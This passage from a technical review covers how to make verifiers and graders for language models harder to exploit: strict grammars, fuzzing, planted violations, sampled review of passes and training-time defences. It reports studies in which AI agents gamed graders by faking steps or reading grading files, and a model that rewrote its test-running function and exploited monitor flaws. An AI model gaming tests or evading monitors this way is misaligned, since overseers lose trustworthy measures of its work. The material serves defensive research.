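A developer can avoid many ambiguities by accepting only one simple format. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) recommend writing a grammar for the valid inputs, generating a parser from it automatically, and rejecting everything else. They contrast this with the common practice of searching inputs for known bad patterns. For a database application, they suggest defining the small part of the query language its users need and accepting only that.

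A program that searches for valid items can ignore the text around them, but a parser that matches the whole input must account for every character. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* illustrates the difference with tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to another program. Its author, Ray, gave a verifier 500 incorrect calls in JSON, a common format for structured data, and added one requirement at a time.

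| Requirement added | Incorrect calls still accepted |
|---|---|
| The required fields are present | 437 |
| The tool name is correct | 374 |
| The values are correct | 187 |
| There are no unexpected fields | 124 |
| No field appears twice | 62 |
| There is no text outside the JSON object | 0 |

Checking the tool name and values fixed a weak check. The last two requirements dealt with content the parser had missed, either by keeping only one of two duplicate fields or by pulling a valid object out of a longer text. Ray wrote the incorrect calls to cover particular faults, so the numbers don't measure how often models make each mistake.

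A checker can apply the same approach to prose by requiring every sentence either to produce a claim or to receive a label such as "opinion" or "question". A sentence with neither would fail or go to a reviewer. This would expose many of VeriScore's omissions, which often involved whole sentences. It would not expose a claim the extractor missed if it had extracted another from the same sentence. A factual claim that the extractor mislabels as an opinion would also escape the check.

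### The price of strictness

Strict formats and failing closed both increase false rejections. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are good, and a tolerant verifier accepts all 900 and five of the 100 bad ones. A stricter verifier that stops those five but rejects 10% of the good answers loses 90 good answers. This may be worthwhile if the answers are commands that an agent will run, but not if the aim is to measure a model's ability.

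Ray compares two open-source mathematics verifiers to illustrate this trade-off. On 60 incorrect and 40 correct responses, Math-Verify accepted 50 and could parse 90, while a stricter verifier accepted 40 and could parse 76. However, both verifiers accepted all 40 correct responses, so neither falsely rejected any. The ten others that Math-Verify accepted were responses Ray had labelled as incorrect. Those labels depend on Ray's format requirement, because the ten responses contained the expected value but did not present it as a final answer in the required way.

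The harm was much clearer for the grader that accepted only an "Answer:" line and so failed most of Qwen3-8B's correct answers. In training, the harm may shrink over time because a model can learn the required format, as it did in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. A model can't adapt this way during a benchmark.

A verifier that rejects whatever it cannot parse can also look better than it is. Ray gave 80 incorrect tool calls to jsonschema, a program that checks whether JSON data follows a given structure, and it accepted none. But it had not parsed any of them, so the result doesn't show whether its rules would have caught the errors. Ray therefore recommends reporting acceptance and coverage alongside the false acceptance rate.

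### Why tests cannot prove that two parsers agree

If two programs must keep separate parsers, a developer might try to prove that the parsers always agree. Whether such a proof is possible depends on the format.

A grammar is a set of rules that determines which strings are valid. The simplest, called regular grammars, describe patterns (such as dates) that a program can recognise with a fixed amount of memory. Context-free grammars also allow unlimited nesting, such as brackets inside brackets. A context-free language is deterministic if a parser can read it from left to right without guessing which rule applies.

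Two grammars are equivalent if they accept exactly the same strings. As Sassaman and colleagues explain, an algorithm can always determine whether two regular or deterministic context-free grammars are equivalent. For context-free grammars in general, equivalence is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine it correctly for every pair.

Testing cannot prove that the two grammars are equivalent. A tester could check every possible string against both grammars, from shortest to longest, and would eventually find a string that only one accepts if the grammars differ. If they are equivalent, the search never ends, because the tester can never rule out a difference in a longer string. Even a search with a length limit quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ strings of ten printable characters.

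Ali and Smith point out that this result addresses a slightly different question from the one that matters for security, because two parsers can accept the same strings and still divide them into different parts. The stricter question, whether two grammars accept the same strings and give each one the same structure, is decidable for all context-free grammars. One method puts brackets around whatever each rule produces, so that the string records its structure. The bracketed grammars are deterministic, so an algorithm can compare them.

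Few programs come with a grammar to compare. Ali and Smith note that developers often scatter parsing code throughout a program, and they found one parser that only searched its input for a keyword. A language model used as an extraction step has no written grammar. Comparing structures would also have missed GitLab's upload flaw, because that flaw was a difference in meaning.

A restricted format makes such proofs possible in principle and lets both programs use parsers generated from the same grammar. Sassaman and colleagues recommend using the simplest kind of grammar that can do the job. They consider JSON close to ideal for nested data, but its specification only recommends unique field names, so parsers may keep different values when a name appears twice. A strict JSON format therefore needs its own rule against duplicate names.

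### Fuzzing and planted violations

Developers can look for gaps by fuzzing a verifier, which means giving it many generated inputs to find those it handles badly. Ray did this before any training. Ray gave test responses with known correct verdicts to a deliberately buggy verifier and a stricter version, and recorded the responses that only the buggy one accepted.

The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of incorrect mathematics answers, 87% of incorrect tool calls and 56% of incorrect programs, while the strict versions accepted none. One bug in the mathematics verifier was that it extracted the first number in a response, even if the final answer was different. Requiring a marked final answer reduced the number of incorrect answers it accepted from 100 to 28 out of 120, the largest improvement from any single change to that verifier.

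Ray also tested how quickly a search program could find an error the verifier accepted, using only the verifier's rewards. The program found one within two attempts in 94 of 100 mathematics trials. But it chose from a fixed set of templates that already included such errors, so the result doesn't show how quickly a language model would find one.

These tests needed only an ordinary computer, but their main limitation is that they cover only the faults their designer thought of. The strict verifiers' perfect record is weak evidence because Ray designed them with the same faults in mind. Ali and Smith add that fuzzers may not find every difference between two parsers. Xin's method of rewriting correct answers likewise tests only the chosen kinds of rewrite.

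A developer can also measure extraction recall by planting known violations. Suppose reviewers confirm that 200 answers have a citation for every claim, and the developer then removes one citation from each. If the verifier flags 170 of the altered answers, its detection rate is 85%. The extracted lists show what happened to the other 30. If 24 of the uncited claims are missing from the lists, and the other six are present but passed the check, then

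extraction recall = 176 ÷ 200 = 88%

sensitivity of the check = 170 ÷ 176 ≈ 97%

In this case, the developer should work on the extraction step first.

The developer should report results separately for each format, which requires a fair number of tests per format. Even if the extractor finds all 50 violations planted in one format, it could still miss up to about 6% of violations in that format, at the usual 95% confidence level. Taking the formats from the model's own recent outputs makes the test more realistic, but a planted violation may still be easier to find than one the model writes itself.

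### Comparing several extractors

Running two extractors on the same output can reveal omissions without a list of correct items. If only one returns a claim, a person can check whether the other missed it. If the rule applies to every claim, the verifier can also check all the claims that either extractor found. This can raise recall and cannot lower it, but claims that an extractor invents or garbles will cause more false rejections.

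The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many claims both extractors missed. Suppose one finds 90 claims and the other finds 80, with 75 in common. Together they have found 95. If their misses are independent, the estimated total is

90 × 80 ÷ 75 = 96

so they have probably missed about one. Now suppose the document also contains 20 claims in a format that neither can read. The two lists would be exactly the same, and so would the estimate, but the extractors would have missed about 21 claims. Agreement is therefore weak evidence when extractors may share a blind format. CAPE's combination of several extractors is open to the same problem. Extractors that work in different ways, such as a language model and a fixed set of rules, are less likely to share blind formats.

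### Reviewing a sample of passes

Reviewers can read a random sample of outputs that passed the checks to find gaps that nobody anticipated. They have to read the raw outputs, because the extracted items omit whatever the extraction step missed.

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen passes and find no violation. If a share *p* of all passes contained one, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest value of *p* that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

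(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

If reviewers check a random sample of about 300 passes and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all passes contain one. For a sample of *n* passes with no violations, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% would require about 3,000 passes.

A 1% limit on the share of passes that contain a violation can still allow a verifier to miss many of the outputs with violations. Suppose the verifier has graded 10,000 outputs and correctly failed 100. If 1% of the 9,900 passes contain a violation, it has missed 99 of the 199 outputs with violations, or about half.

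The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every violation in the outputs they read. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises to about 1.2%. A random sample may also miss a rare format. If a blind format accounts for one in 500 passes, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none. Reviewers can reduce this risk by reading a separate sample of outputs with unusual layouts or a lot of unextracted text. During training, they need to repeat the review because the model's outputs change.

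Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, used this kind of review to check a program that detected exploits by AI agents. A manual review of 50 randomly chosen unflagged runs found no missed exploits. By the same calculation, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still have contained one. That limit is high relative to the exploit rates Thaman reports, which are 6.5% in the ordinary environment and 0.8% in a more secure one. The review was too small to confirm that the true rate in the secure environment was that low, and Thaman treats the reported rates as lower bounds.

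### Making the grader harder to exploit

Thaman tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data and searching server logs. In the ordinary environment, agents could access the files used for grading, as they can in many public benchmarks. Thaman added four protections, first separately and then together.

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| File names or other intermediate details vary between runs | 5.2% |
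| The grader verifies each step | 4.4% |
| Agents can open only the files they need | 4.1% |
| The grader is isolated, strict about format and fails closed | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The protections did not measurably reduce the agents' success on the tasks, which was 83.2% without them and 82.8% with all four. The most effective single protection required a strict format, failed closed, moved the grader outside the agents' environment, and protected the grader's files. Because these changes were tested together, the experiment doesn't show how much the strict format contributed.

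More than half of the exploits involved skipping or faking required steps, or finding the answer in files that weren't part of the task, rather than missed content. Thaman tested finished models and did not train any against the stronger grader, so the results show that the protections stopped existing exploits but not whether they would work during training.

### Defences during training

An exact verifier that is too slow or expensive to grade every response can still help on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tested this in their arithmetic experiments by alternating an exact verifier with the flawed ones. When a flawed verifier alone would have caused a plateau, using the exact one every ten steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. When the flaw would have caused a collapse, the same schedule slowed the collapse only slightly, and the researchers had to use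 the exact verifier every second step to prevent it.

In most of these runs, the models still learned to trigger the flaw but combined the trigger with correct working. The flawed verifier then accepted every response, so all advantages on its steps were zero and the model learned only from the exact verifier. The extraction gap would therefore remain after training. In the citation example, the model might learn to include citations but keep using the unreadable format, and the verifier would still miss any later violation there.

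The arithmetic verifier took almost no resources to run, but having a person read the responses would take many hours. With 256 responses per step and 500 steps, grading every tenth step would mean reading 12,800 responses, which would take about 213 hours at one minute each. Grading every second step would mean reading 64,000 responses, which would take about 1,067 hours.

Moya and colleagues developed a method that uses fewer audits. Each audit checks whether one accepted response is correct, and the training algorithm uses the results to adjust its updates so that accepted errors become less likely and correct responses more likely. They proved that this works at a given point in training if the adjustment is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's tendency to reinforce errors. In their language model experiment, correctness had been falling while the reward rose, and the adjustment reversed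 the fall. For missed content, the auditors would again need to read the raw responses.

A training system can also use a separate monitor to flag suspicious responses. *Steering RL Training* (2025) tested this on a case of tampering where Qwen3-4B could replace the function that ran the tests on its code. Without a defence, the trained model exploited this loophole in 79% of its evaluation responses. The researchers either penalised the responses that a monitor flagged or left them out of the training updates.

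With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced exploitation to about zero, and leaving out the flagged responses reduced it to 0.9%. With less accurate monitors, penalties prevented more exploitation than leaving out responses did, but they also did more damage to the model's coding ability. The monitor's accuracy alone did not determine how much exploitation remained. A monitor that was deliberately wrong 10% of the time left an average exploitation rate of 15%, while one that used the model's internal activations reduced exploitation to zero despite being 80% accurate in training. In some runs, the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor.

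A developer must similarly choose whether to penalise or leave out responses with text that the extraction step can't account for. These results suggest that penalising them would discourage the format more strongly, but would also do more harm if much of the unextracted text contained no violations.

Of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, only seven tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models. The defences included Egashira and colleagues' periodic exact verifier, the stricter checker in the trains study and a hardened judge. The studies tested them against planted errors in the verdict, weak checks, unreliable judge models and graders that a model could overwrite, but not against an extraction step that consistently skips a particular format.
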